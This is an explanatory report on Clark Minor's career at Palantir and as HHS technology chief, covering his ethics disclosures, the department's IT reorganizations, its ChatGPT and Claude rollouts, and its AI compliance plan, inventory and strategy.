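# Clark Minor's career at Palantir and the US Department of Health and Human Services

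## Education and career at Palantir

Clark Minor is a software engineer who spent more than ten years at Palantir Technologies, which sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses. He then joined the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in February 2025 as Chief Technology Officer, became its Chief Information Officer (CIO) that May, and also served as its acting Chief AI Officer. By late July 2026, HHS listed another official as acting CIO. Jamison (2026) reported in *David Hong Named Acting CIO at HHS After Clark Minor Exit* that Minor would stay on as an adviser during the change of leadership.

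HHS is the federal department for health and welfare. Its component agencies, which it calls Divisions, include the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines; the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research; the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which tracks disease; and the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for older and poorer Americans. Together, the Divisions hold insurance claims, research data and outbreak reports on a very large share of the population.

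The CIO is responsible for the computer systems that store all this. According to HHS's *Jennifer Wendel*, the official biography of Minor's predecessor, the job covers IT systems and their security for a workforce that then numbered over 83,000, along with IT policy, high-priority projects and planning technology spending. A CTO's job is narrower. When HHS reorganized its technology leadership in March 2026, it put the CTO in charge of technology strategy and innovation, and placed both the CTO and the Chief AI Officer under the CIO. Every federal agency must name a Chief AI Officer to coordinate its own use of AI.

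Little about Minor's education is public. *HHS IT Office recruits new Chief from Palantir*, a short item on OrangeSlices AI, a trade site for government contractors, calls him an "MIT grad" but gives no degree, field or year. The claim is plausible but unconfirmed. Neither Nextgov/FCW's *Palantir alum appointed to top tech role at HHS* nor the report of his appointment by MeriTalk, another government technology outlet, mentions his education. The leadership page for HHS's technology office (HHS, 2026) had no biography of him on July 28, 2026, but he had left the post by then.

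### Engineer and head of cloud

Palantir began with the investor Peter Thiel's idea that software like the fraud detection at PayPal, the payments company he had co-founded, could help find terrorists. In 2004 Thiel paid for a prototype, which a PayPal engineer and two Stanford students built, and hired Alex Karp as chief executive. Palantir's customers typically have plenty of data but no easy way to use it together. An intelligence agency, for example, might keep travel records, phone records and informants' reports in separate databases, each with its own format and access rules.

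Gotham, Palantir's platform for intelligence, military and police users, addresses this by turning records into objects (a person, a vehicle, a meeting) and recording the links between them. An analyst can start from one name and follow its connections across all the sources on a network diagram, map or timeline. Permissions attach to the underlying data, so two analysts who run the same search may see different results. A second platform, Foundry, does comparable work for companies and civilian agencies, which use it to combine data on supplies, staff or patients and to build applications that use the data. More recently, customers have added language models. The Information reported in March 2026 that government users had been running Anthropic's models through Palantir to find patterns in large volumes of classified data.

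Minor started as a software engineer and later led platform infrastructure and cloud strategy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Palantir Veteran to Run Data, IT Security for RFK Jr.’s HHS* (2025). OrangeSlices AI adds that he worked on Gotham. His last title was Global Head of Cloud. The accounts of his appointment do not specify which parts of Gotham he built, which customers he served or how large his team was.

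Infrastructure is the servers, storage and networks that applications run on, along with the tools that install new versions and alert engineers when something fails. To serve an ordinary corporate customer, a software company rents most of this from a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft and updates its product over the internet, often many times a day. Serving government customers is more complicated. Some require data centers reserved for the public sector. Classified networks are not connected to the internet, so engineers must bring in each update through a controlled transfer and cannot log in from the office when a server malfunctions.

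Before a federal agency may use a system, an official must grant it a security approval called an authority to operate (ATO). The vendor documents its safeguards (who can log in, how the system encrypts data, what it logs, how fast engineers fix known flaws), assessors test them, and the official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. After approval, the vendor must keep scanning for vulnerabilities, fix them by a deadline and report significant changes. A head of cloud at a company like Palantir therefore spends much of the job on compliance and cost, as well as on engineering. That is reasonable preparation for a CIO, whose department grants these approvals, but less obviously for running a department's AI policy. Nothing published about Minor's Palantir years describes work on machine learning.

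### How long he was there

Press accounts differ on how long Minor worked at Palantir. MeriTalk reported nearly 12 years in 2025 and again in July 2026, Jamison wrote "more than 12 years", and Nextgov/FCW reported 13. Minor listed a shorter period in his federal financial disclosure, from August 2013 to April 2024, or about ten years and eight months. ProPublica's *Clark Minor* reproduces the disclosure as part of a collection of ethics documents from the Trump administration.

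The disclosure is the better evidence, because officials who knowingly falsify one face legal penalties. Its details are also consistent. The entry for Minor's Palantir retirement plan is dated August 1, 2013, and the form lists $244,000 in Palantir salary and bonus, which fits a departure in 2024 because new officials report income for the current and previous calendar years. The "nearly 12" figure can be explained by counting from August 2013 to his arrival at HHS in 2025, on the assumption that he moved there directly from Palantir. Even on that count, thirteen years would require a start in early 2012, so either the number is wrong or it includes earlier work, perhaps an internship, that the disclosure omits.

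The disclosure does not show when Minor stopped being an engineer and became an executive. It lists him as Global Head of Cloud for the entire period, which can hardly be right, since he joined as a software engineer. The form has fields for a position and a pair of dates, and Minor evidently entered the last title he held.

Minor left Palantir about ten months before he joined HHS. He listed no other outside position on the form, paid or unpaid, and no other source of compensation above $5,000 in a year, so he most likely had no regular job between April 2024 and February 2025.

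### The patents

Three Palantir patents name a Clark Minor of Palo Alto, California, among their inventors. Patent Leaderboard's *Clark Minor* lists them as US 9,792,020 (granted October 2017), US 10,460,486 (October 2019) and US 11,030,781 (June 2021). This is very probably the same man, because the name and employer match and the filings run from December 2015 to September 2019, within the years Minor gave on his disclosure. Neither Minor nor Palantir has publicly confirmed this.

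The three are effectively one invention, since the second and third are continuations, meaning applications that reuse the original description but make somewhat different legal claims. The latest, *Systems for collecting, aggregating, and storing data* (Kelley, Scott et al., 2021), describes a tool for someone who has to monitor more machines than one person can follow. A companion document from the same family, with the same title, gives the robots in a factory and the oil or gas wells in a region as examples.

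The software collects sensor readings from each machine and uses them to work out measures for a given period, such as whether a well is operating and how much it produced that week. It sorts the machines into groups and combines the measures for each group. The user first sees the groups, with graphs and the change since the last period, and can click on one to see which machines caused a drop in output. Another screen plots the cumulative cost of maintenance and other jobs against production, which helps the user judge whether a group of wells still pays for itself.

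When a machine stops working, the software flags it for review and stores the reason for the stoppage. The flag disappears once the user has looked at it, but it comes back after a set time or as soon as the data no longer fit the stated reason. For example, if operators have closed a well because of low pressure and the sensors later show normal pressure, the software flags the well again, and somebody has to ask why it is still shut.

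The patents describe useful industrial software. Their claims use arithmetic and rules, with no machine learning, and have no particular connection to health care or cloud computing. The patents also show little about Minor's own contribution, because each lists 29 inventors without recording who came up with what.

### Palantir's contracts with HHS and Minor's stock

Palantir was already an established supplier to HHS when Minor joined the department. Its software had powered the COVID-19 data reporting behind HHS Protect, the department's pandemic data platform, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Revolving Door Project's *DOGE Agent* (2025) lists larger deals that followed. In 2022, the CDC awarded Palantir a five-year, $443 million contract to modernize public health infrastructure, and HHS agreed to a five-year, $90 million contract for access to Foundry. In 2024, the Advanced Research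 Projects Agency for Health, an HHS agency that funds ambitious medical research, added a two-year, $19 million contract for software and AI to track its programs. The same profile cites a Bloomberg figure of nearly $300 million in transactions between Palantir and HHS over fiscal years 2021 to 2024. That figure should not be added to the contract values, which cover the contracts' full terms rather than those four years. On their original terms, both 2022 contracts would run until 2027, beyond Minor's time in office.

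The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks the corporate ties of federal officials, published a profile of Minor on April 4, 2025. The profile was part of a series on people reportedly working for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's now-defunct cost-cutting organization. The group objects that an official in charge of the department's cybersecurity and data privacy came from a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in business there. It also raises concerns about Palantir's other work. It cites Amnesty International, which found a high risk that Palantir contributes to human rights violations against migrants through its work for US immigration authorities, and notes criticism of the company's AI tools for the Israeli military.

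The first argument is stronger than the second. Palantir's work on immigration and in Gaza may be a reason for HHS to choose another supplier, but the profile offers no evidence that Minor worked on either. It also gets his job wrong. According to Nextgov/FCW, he was still CTO in April 2025. The group itself lists his connection to Elon Musk, who led DOGE, as "Unknown". The contracts are real, though, and Minor was not the only Palantir veteran with influence over federal technology. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal CIO, had spent a decade there. Neither Minor nor HHS appears to have answered the criticism in public. The department did not respond to Nextgov/FCW's questions about his appointment and declined MeriTalk's requests for comment.

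Minor's Palantir shares, which the profile does not mention, raise a more definite problem. He disclosed common stock worth between $1 million and $5 million. He had already sold a separate grant of restricted stock units for a gain of between $100,000 and $1 million. A federal criminal statute bars executive-branch employees from taking part, personally and substantially, in a specific matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The rules exempt holdings of publicly traded stock up to $15,000 for a matter such as a contract. Minor's holding was at least 66 times that limit. While he held it, he could not lawfully have worked on the renewal of a Palantir contract, for instance, unless the department had granted him a waiver.

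Minor sold Palantir stock on July 9, 2025, about five months after he joined HHS and two months after he became CIO. The reported value of the sale, again $1 million to $5 million, suggests that he sold the whole holding, though the range is too wide to confirm it. How he handled Palantir business in the meantime is unknown. ProPublica's page on him includes no recusal agreement, but its absence is weak evidence because officials who do not need Senate confirmation can recuse themselves without publishing anything. Neither ProPublica nor the Revolving Door Project identifies a Palantir contract decision in which he took part.

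A second rule concerns former employers. For one year after leaving a company, an official should generally stay out of matters to which that company is a party if a reasonable person would doubt the official's impartiality, unless an ethics officer approves. If Minor had gone straight from Palantir to HHS, as the longer press figures imply, that year would have lasted until early 2026. By his own dates, it ended in April 2025, a month before he became CIO. If the July sale covered all his shares, neither rule kept him away from Palantir's contracts during his last year in the post. The critics' remaining worry is that a man who spent a decade at a company may favor its products even if he owns none of its stock. These rules address that worry only for the first year after he leaves the company.

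## Posts and authority at HHS, 2025 to 2026

Minor was CTO of HHS from February to May 2025 and CIO from May 2025 until the summer of 2026. By August 2025 he was also acting Chief AI Officer (CAIO).

### From CTO to CIO

In February 2025 Bloomberg reported that HHS had picked Minor as CIO, but Jennifer Wendel still held that job. ProPublica's *Elon Musk’s Demolition Crew*, a running list of people with reported ties to DOGE, added Minor on March 13 as CTO and cited the HHS employee directory. The internal email that named him CIO in May, which Nextgov/FCW obtained, also described him as the former CTO. Bloomberg may have picked up a plan that HHS then delayed, but the directory and the email are the department's own records and show that Minor was CTO before he became CIO. ProPublica's entry also calls Minor an MIT graduate, which gives some support to the OrangeSlices AI item on his education.

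The CIO post opened because Wendel took the administration's deferred resignation offer, under which federal employees agreed to quit in exchange for some months of pay. She had worked in the federal government since 1996 and in the CIO's office since early 2023.

### Acting Chief AI Officer

At least one person, and probably two, served as chief AI officer (CAIO) before Minor. Micky Tripathi, who led the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), was acting CAIO in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Staffing, AI policy top of mind for HHS’s new technology-focused assistant secretary*. On April 30, 2025, Politico reported that HHS had appointed Peter Bowman-Davis, who was on leave from Yale University and working as a senior adviser in Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s office. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS taps AI chief* summarizes that report, which relied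 on internal documents and an unnamed official and on which HHS would not comment. The timing is consistent with an April 3 White House budget office order that gave every agency 60 days to name a CAIO.

How long Bowman-Davis served is not public. HHS's *Contact Us*, a staff listing that the department last reviewed on August 15, 2025, lists Minor as both CIO and acting CAIO. If Politico was right, Minor took over the AI post in the fifteen weeks before that review. Press accounts sometimes drop "acting", as Jamison did, but HHS was still using it in February 2026, and there is no sign that the department ever made the appointment permanent.

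### Reported links to DOGE

Reporters have often connected Minor with DOGE, but none has published evidence that he worked for it. His membership is hard to rule out because DOGE operated through teams inside federal agencies. Some team members were on loan from the White House or another agency, while others were ordinary employees of the agency itself. The AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, explained this arrangement in a lawsuit over the teams' access to government data (AFL-CIO's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Their Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025)).

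ProPublica's DOGE list connects Minor to HHS and NIH. It links him to Elon Musk only through his work at Palantir, whose co-founder Peter Thiel is a business associate of Musk. ProPublica found one man on the list in the HHS directory under the title "Senior Advisor - DOGE", and found DOGE email addresses for several people at other agencies, but it reports no similar evidence about Minor. Being on the list does not prove that someone belonged to DOGE. Allan Mangaser, another Palantir veteran on it, told ProPublica in April 2026 that he had never been a member.

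Ten DOGE team members at HHS had access to 19 systems that held sensitive personal information, according to the AFL-CIO's filing in the lawsuit. Two of the systems belonged to the Medicare agency and contained Social Security numbers, bank details, diagnosis codes and medical notes. Wendel, who testified for HHS, said that the department had not refused any of the team's requests and had never before given individual employees such broad access. Wired's *Here's All the Health and Human Services Data DOGE Has Access To* names seven people from the government's list, not including Minor.

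HHS began giving DOGE teams access to its systems before Minor joined the department. One team member could open its contracting system on January 29, 2025. The lawsuit over this access was still going when Minor ran the CIO's office. Federal privacy law lets an agency share personal records with its own employees if they need them for their work, so whether the access was legal depends largely on who employed the DOGE teams. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* (2026) describes a ruling in which Judge John Bates found that the way HHS had granted access was inconsistent with privacy law, but left the employment question open.

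Zachary Terrell, who was on the government's list, became CTO of HHS in September 2025. Three officials confirmed the title to FedScoop, whose story the blogger lambert reposted in *HHS Has a New DOGE-affiliated Technology Chief*. Terrell had worked on DOGE's cancellation of research grants at the National Science Foundation, where he kept a position. From March 2026, his post at HHS reported to Minor's.

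### The office he took over

Minor became CIO during a restructuring in which HHS was cutting 20,000 jobs and centralizing functions such as IT and human resources. In April 2025 the department laid off about half of the Office of the Chief Information Officer (OCIO). It reassigned all of the office's senior career executives to the Indian Health Service, giving them a choice of a few locations in Montana, Alaska and Oklahoma.

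The head of the office's operations group announced his retirement around the same time. One anonymous employee told Nextgov/FCW that the departures had caused "a giant brain drain" and that people had been more energized while fighting COVID. This is only one person's account of morale, but the office did lose experienced managers. The cuts came while Minor was CTO, but there are no reports that he had a part in them.

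HHS was slow to fill the gaps in OCIO's leadership. In August 2025 it listed ten leadership roles in the office, five of them held by acting officials. In February 2026 it removed Kevin Duvall, the deputy CIO and acting deputy CAIO, from the listing. David Hong became acting deputy CIO, and Arman Sharma took over the AI role. After one other change of title, acting officials held seven of the ten roles, as Alder reported in *HHS reports changes in deputy IT, artificial intelligence leadership*.

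Nextgov/FCW's *HHS IT leadership experiences additional shakeup* (2026) counted people instead of roles and found that six of the eight top officials held at least one acting role. The six included Minor, who was permanent as CIO but acting in the AI post, so the figure somewhat overstates how provisional the leadership was. HHS did not explain the changes to either outlet.

Minor was HHS's tenth CIO in nine years, according to Federal News Network's *HHS CIO regains authority in latest reorganization* (2026). In March 2026, the FDA, NIH, CDC and the agency that funds health care in underserved areas all had acting CIOs. NIH's last permanent CIO had stayed nine months. A department CIO who wants to merge networks or replace old systems across HHS has to work through the agencies' CIOs, who may leave before the project is finished.

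### Who controlled technology, AI and data

Until 2024, the CTO, the CAIO and the Chief Data Officer (CDO) all worked in OCIO. That year, under the Biden administration, HHS moved the three roles to ONC, which usually works outside the department, setting standards for exchanging medical records and certifying the software that doctors and hospitals use to keep them. ONC's head, Tripathi, received a second title, Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy. ONC now set the department's technology, data and AI policy. The CIO still ran the department's systems and most of its cybersecurity, but lost some cybersecurity functions, including a program for sharing information with the health care industry.

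Tripathi told FedScoop that he would first fill the three posts, then turn to AI policy and compliance with the White House's AI rules. He worried that employees would "shy away" from AI tools for fear of breaking a rule, and wanted clear guidelines so that they would feel comfortable using the tools. This is a good reason to write an AI policy, but it doesn't explain why ONC should write it. A better argument for ONC is that it already had staff who wrote technology policy, and that an office which does not run the department's systems can judge them more independently.

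Some former officials thought the arrangement sensible at the time, but others in the department came to dislike it. One HHS source told Federal News Network that it mixed internal operations with an office that deals with the health care sector, "and it was dumb". The practical objection is that ONC could write a rule about, say, which data employees may enter into a chatbot, but OCIO would have to build the rule into the software and check that employees followed it.

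HHS reversed the change on March 31, 2026 (HHS, 2026). The CTO, CAIO and CDO roles returned to OCIO, and ONC lost its second title. The CTO was to work on strategy, the CAIO was to lead "responsible, trustworthy artificial intelligence", and the CDO was to lead data governance and analysis across the department. HHS argued that this would connect policy with operations and strengthen the CIO's legal responsibility for IT, cybersecurity and data.

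Minor said in the announcement that having the three functions together would let HHS "move faster on shared platforms, protect our systems more effectively" and give the Divisions the technology they needed. He added that OCIO's close partnership with ONC would keep the department's infrastructure ready for new policies and standards. He gave no targets, deadlines or examples of projects that the old structure had held up, so it is hard to judge whether the change delivered what he promised.

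For AI, the announcement mostly formalized HHS's existing arrangement. The department had listed Minor as acting CAIO within OCIO since at least August 2025, more than seven months before it formally moved the role there. His first post, as CTO in early 2025, was similarly irregular because the job formally belonged to ONC.

Under the new structure, the CAIO reported to the CIO, and Minor held both posts. This probably sped up decisions, since nobody had to negotiate between two offices. But it also put him in charge of both supplying AI tools and making sure that the department used them responsibly. A separate CAIO under the CIO would at least have been a second person with a duty to object.

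### The limits of the job

Minor's authority covered the department's own technology, not AI in health care generally. ONC kept the job of leading coordination on AI in clinical care, and its head still reported directly to Kennedy, not to the CIO. The FDA still decided which AI products that count as medical devices could be sold, and the Medicare agency still decided what Medicare would pay for. Minor's side of the department set the rules for an HHS employee using a chatbot to summarize public comments, but not for a hospital buying software to detect strokes on brain scans.

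HHS's Divisions kept their own technology leaders. The FDA named its first chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, in May 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review. In June 2026 Kennedy approved a new technology and products office at the Medicare agency. Under the Federal Register notice, the office is responsible for modernizing the technology behind Medicare and Medicaid, subject to IT and cybersecurity oversight by the agency's own CIO.

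Congress passed the Federal IT Acquisition Reform Act in 2014 to give department CIOs more control over technology spending and projects. HHS leaders told the White House budget office and lawmakers that giving their CIO authority over every IT project would not work. According to Federal News Network, they never fully supported the law's provisions on CIO authority.

Under Minor the department was moving toward centralizing its IT. HHS's *Leadership* page, in a copy saved in July 2026, links to OCIO initiatives to consolidate networks and human resources systems, coordinate technology purchasing and modernize how HHS grants authorities to operate. It is unclear how much control over budgets and staff had passed from the Divisions to Minor by then. In June 2026 HHS leaders reported that the health care sector wanted the department to coordinate its AI strategy across its agencies (Olsen,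 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

### Departure

On July 28, 2026, HHS's leadership page listed Hong as acting CIO and no longer mentioned Minor. FedScoop's *Clark Minor out as Health and Human Services’ IT chief* cited an unnamed agency source who said that Minor had given notice to Kennedy and would stay on as an adviser. HHS did not answer questions about the timing. Dille, writing for MeriTalk, could not establish when Minor had left the post either, and noted that neither Minor nor Hong had updated his LinkedIn profile.

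Reporters noticed the change on July 28, but it is unclear when HHS changed the page, so that date may not be when he stopped being CIO. If he stepped down around then, he had been CIO for about 14 months. Neither he nor HHS has publicly given a reason, a final date or a next job.

Minor was one of several federal technology chiefs to leave that summer. Barbaccia, the federal CIO, was due to leave at the end of August. The Interior Department's technology chief had already left, and the Transportation Department's planned to leave in September. The HHS page no longer listed Terrell and showed the CTO post as vacant.

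Hong's background is in data protection and regulatory compliance. He had been chief data and AI officer at the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office, and before that held senior posts at Microsoft, Deutsche Bank and Capital One. The July page listed no CAIO. Sharma, whose deputy CAIO title no longer included "acting", was in charge of carrying out the department's AI strategy.

By November 12, Hong was acting CIO and acting head of AI, two jobs Minor had also held together, and HHS still had no CTO, according to FedScoop's *Patrick Newbold to depart as top CMS tech official* (2026). Newbold, the CIO of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), was also about to leave after two years in the post.

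## AI deployment, rules and public statements

In September 2025, four months after Minor became CIO, HHS gave ChatGPT to its entire staff. The FDA and some other parts of the department already had their own AI language models. Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill told everyone else in an email that they could log in immediately with their government address. He wrote that Minor was leading the rollout and had taken precautions so that staff would work in "a high-security environment", according to 404 Media's *HHS Asks All Employees to Start Using ChatGPT*. The quoted parts of the email do not describe the precautions.

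### Security and data rules for ChatGPT

Some of them appear in HHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2025), a privacy assessment of ChatGPT that officials approved on August 29. The document lists the system's security category as "moderate" and gives the same day as the actual or planned date of its ATO. Federal agencies rate each system low, moderate or high by the harm a breach could do, and higher ratings require more safeguards. A moderate rating means a breach could do serious harm, and a high rating means the harm could be severe or catastrophic. O'Neill's "high-security" was therefore his own description, not the formal rating.

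The email and the assessment conflict on what staff may type in. O'Neill allowed "most internal data", including routine, non-sensitive personal details and procurement-sensitive data, such as notes on competing bids for a contract. He ruled out sensitive personal information such as Social Security and bank account numbers, along with classified material, export-controlled data and companies' confidential commercial information. The guidelines in the assessment were much stricter, prohibiting all personal and health information, procurement-sensitive data and internal deliberations. HHS may have relaxed its rules in the days between the two, but the published assessment does not reflect a change.

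According to the assessment, ChatGPT stores data for 30 days, encrypts it and does not share it externally, but "will train the model on personal inputs for optimization". If so, text that staff entered could influence later versions of the product. The line may be a mistake, because OpenAI does not by default train its models on business customers' data. The form passed four separate reviews with the line in it.

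HHS added a second chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, in December 2025. O'Neill suggested that staff ask both chatbots the same question and compare the answers, and he promised "minimal restrictions on the types of information entered", as Alder reported in *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. The makers of both chatbots were offering them to federal agencies for almost nothing.

HHS had to withdraw Claude less than three months after introducing it, and Minor had little say in its removal or its later return. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on military use of its models, and on February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using them. Arman Sharma, Minor's deputy for AI, emailed staff that HHS was disabling Claude, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini remained available, a department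 spokesperson told Fierce Biotech. One FDA employee told NOTUS that Claude was by far the most useful of the tools for scientific work and that losing it would undo 18 months of effort. A federal judge paused Trump's order on March 26, and HHS then told staff that they could use Claude again, with their old conversations intact (TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion'*).

### The compliance plan

On September 30, 2025, Minor issued HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025). OMB's April memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), told agencies to name a chief AI officer, adopt AI faster, and put extra safeguards on "high-impact" uses, those that can seriously affect people's rights, health or safety. Agencies had 180 days to publish a plan for following it, and Minor's plan is dated the final day.

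The plan made O'Neill head of an AI Governance Board of Division leaders. The board was to oversee all major AI decisions but had to meet only twice a year, so Minor and a second group of senior Division officials would do much of the work between meetings. Minor also promised to speed up authorizations to operate (ATOs) for AI products and to end burdensome internal rules that no higher authority required.

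As acting CAIO, Minor was responsible for the inventory, a public list of the department's AI uses that HHS must update at least once a year. Each entry covers one job for which staff use AI, and entries vary greatly in size. For high-impact uses, he could also waive a safeguard, pause a tool until its owners had reduced the risk, or halt it altogether.

### How the rules would apply to a clinic's software

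Suppose the Indian Health Service wants software that ranks diabetes patients by their risk of complications, so that nurses know whom to call first. The Division would enter the software in the inventory and decide whether it was high-impact. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, a person's health or access to services. M-25-21 presumes that assessing patients' risk qualifies. The Division could argue otherwise, but an official would have to notify the CAIO in writing, and the CAIO could overrule the official at any time.

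Whether the software was high-impact would depend on how the nurses used the ranking. If they started at the top of the list and called patients until the day ended, the ranking would determine who got a call, and the software would be high-impact even though a human made every call. If they chose patients from the medical charts and only glanced at the ranking afterward, the Division would have a fair case for an exemption.

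The clinic might start with a pilot, which can run without the full safeguards if it is small and short and the CAIO certifies it. Patients should be able to opt out where possible.

The Division would have to test the software before full use. It could run the software on old records and check whether the patients it ranked highest later became ill. If the vendor would not share the model, testers could feed it sample cases and study the results. The Division would also write an impact assessment covering the software's purpose, benefits and costs, the quality of its data, and its effects on privacy and civil rights. While writing it, staff should notice that patients who live far from the clinic visit less often, so their records may make them look healthier than they are. An employee who had not helped develop the software would review the assessment, and another official would sign it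 to accept the remaining risk.

Five more safeguards cover daily use. The Division must monitor the software's performance, train the nurses to interpret the ranking, and have people oversee the software and answer for the results. Where appropriate, it must also offer patients a human review and a chance to appeal, and invite feedback from staff and the public. The software would also need an ATO, which covers security and privacy but not the ranking's accuracy or fairness.

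If the Division could not meet one of these requirements, it could ask Minor for a waiver. To grant one, he would have to find in writing that the requirement would make the software riskier overall or would unacceptably impede critical work. He could not delegate the decision. He would have to report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year. Without a waiver, any high-impact tool in use on April 3, 2026 had to meet every requirement or be discontinued.

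### Whether HHS met the deadline

HHS has not publicly shown that it met the deadline. In April 2026, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that the department had not answered questions or posted an updated inventory. A copy of the HHS inventory page saved in June still listed January 29 as the last review date. By contrast, the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses.

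HHS's 2025 inventory labeled only two AI uses high-impact and listed both as not yet deployed, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact,'* so the department appeared to have almost nothing to fix. One use would verify the identity of adults who apply to take in unaccompanied migrant children. The other is iVeri-Fi, an identity-checking tool at the Medicare agency, but its entry contradicts the undeployed status by also listing a contractor as having begun using it in 2024. If the contractor was using it on real applicants, HHS had to bring it into compliance by April.

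The main reason to doubt the number is how low it is. High-impact uses made up 59% of the inventory at Veterans Affairs and 36% at the Justice Department. NASA reported only one, but it does not treat patients or run public insurance. HHS presumed that 13 more of its uses were high-impact and then exempted them. One is a Palantir system that extracts details about parents from notices on children separated from their families at the border. HHS listed the system as affecting safety in 2024, but decided a year later that it only extracts data and is not a principal basis for any decision. That is reasonable if staff also read the notices, but not if nobody checks for details the software misses.

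HHS's classification of a planned tool for scoring scholarship essays by future nurses and other clinicians is harder to defend. HHS wrote that the tool would "do the first cut at scoring", yet did not even presume it to be high-impact. A first cut can end an application, and M-25-21 specifically covers access to education. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, questioned whether HHS was reading "principal basis" faithfully or using it to avoid safeguards, and complained that the published justifications were only two sentences long. Minor had the power to overturn these decisions, but there is no public record of whether he reviewed any of them.

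### Growth in AI uses

The compliance plan and the department's AI strategy have the same date but give different forecasts for the 2025 inventory, and neither explains the difference. Both start from the 271 uses that HHS reported for 2024. Minor's plan forecast that the number would "nearly double", while HHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* projected growth of about 70%, or roughly 460 uses. The final count was 447, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That is an increase of 65%, close to the strategy's projection.

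HHS reported more AI uses than any other agency. The number had already risen 66% in 2024, from 163, according to HHS, so the inventory does not show that AI adoption sped up under Minor, at least in percentage terms. Growth was fastest at the FDA, at 148%, and slower at NIH, at 51% (Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*).

More than half of the 2025 uses were pilots or had not yet reached the pilot stage, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*. The CDC was trying out an OpenAI tool that writes research reports. The department's civil rights office, citing staff shortages, was using ChatGPT to look for patterns in court rulings on Medicaid. HHS named Palantir as the vendor for more than 15 uses, including two that search job descriptions and grants for conflicts with Trump's orders against diversity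 programs. There is no evidence that Minor chose his former employer for any of them.

A Brookings Institution researcher told FedScoop that the HHS inventory was more detailed than most but weak on privacy. Federal law requires agencies to assess the privacy risks of systems that collect personal information and to make the assessments public. Only one entry in the inventory gave the location of its assessment.

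### The AI strategy

HHS dated the strategy September 30, 2025, the deadline M-25-21 had set for publishing it, and announced it on December 4. Minor's compliance plan called the strategy "recently released" before that announcement, so either HHS had already posted it unannounced or he wrote the line expecting it to be out.

The strategy has five pillars: governance and risk management; shared infrastructure; training and tools for staff; reproducible research; and better care and public health. The shared infrastructure pillar is the closest to Minor's cloud work at Palantir. HHS wants to build a "OneHHS AI-integrated Commons" of computing power, data, AI models and testing facilities for all Divisions. For example, a CDC team that needed a model to sort disease reports could adapt one that NIH had already tested, on computers that already met the department's security rules. Sharing these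 resources would save money and spare each Division from building everything itself.

The Commons would also combine insurance claims, medical records, research data and social services data. The strategy calls for "centralization of data and governance" with secure, privacy-preserving access, but doesn't specify a method for protecting privacy or an official to approve requests. It also doesn't include a budget or schedule for the Commons.

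For high-impact uses, the strategy repeats the main safeguards in M-25-21, including testing, independent review, monitoring and safe shutdown. One proposed measure of success is the percentage of high-impact uses with completed assessments and reviews. HHS could reach 100% by completing them for the two high-impact uses in its inventory, which make up less than 1% of its AI uses.

The strategy is more specific about contracts, which must include privacy and civil rights protections and bar vendors from using HHS data to train separate models "without explicit consent". It does not specify whose consent, but M-25-21 recommends a similar term that requires the agency's permission. If the strategy means the same, the clause protects the department from its vendors but gives patients no say over what the department does with their records. The clause is also hard to reconcile with the line about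 model training in the ChatGPT assessment. HHS also wants portable products so that it can change suppliers, a need that became clear when it suddenly lost access to Claude a few months later.

### Criticism of the strategy

Health data drew the most criticism. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Swenson (2025), in *Robert F. Kennedy Jr. turns to AI to make America healthy again*, that individual records have clear safeguards but pooled data analyzed by AI has fewer. The concern is sound, because combining records can identify people even after their names are removed. HHS says in the strategy that it will respect privacy and share data only where the law allows. That offers little reassurance to people who object to what the department considers lawful. HHS had already faced criticism for giving Medicaid recipients' personal data to immigration authorities.

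Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, welcomed the department's enthusiasm and its promises of risk assessments and transparency, but doubted that HHS could meet rigorous standards under Kennedy. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that neither the plan nor the strategy made clear how HHS had prepared for such rapid growth. The plan supports his criticism on one point, because Minor gave HHS until the end of September 2026 to write its waiver procedure, almost six months after the deadline at which Divisions might need a waiver.

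In its press release, HHS (2025) described the strategy as a "first step" focused mainly on internal operations. This is a fair reply to complaints about missing detail, but the strategy also promotes AI that would read patients' medical records and give them personal health guidance. For such AI, HHS asks only for "appropriate disclaimers" and a clear distinction between education and clinical advice.

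### Minor's own words on AI

Minor's fullest public statement on AI is his one-page letter at the front of the strategy. He wrote that AI offered "unprecedented opportunities to improve lives" and would speed up work in precision medicine, drug development and public health. For staff, he promised training and tools that would "augment and empower employees" and automate tedious tasks, but he did not mention that HHS was cutting thousands of jobs at the time.

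He wrote only briefly about security and trust, saying that HHS was "equally committed" to secure and appropriate use and to "the highest standards of transparency and accountability" in its use of AI. The department has not met those standards, because it has left questions unanswered and privacy assessments are missing.

Minor's letter does not discuss specific risks such as false answers, bias, leaks of health data, dependence on a few vendors or staff trusting chatbots too much. O'Neill was more candid in his email about ChatGPT, telling employees to watch for bias, treat answers as suggestions and check original sources before a significant decision. Introductory letters do not usually list risks, and staff may have drafted this one, but Minor does not appear to have discussed these risks publicly elsewhere.

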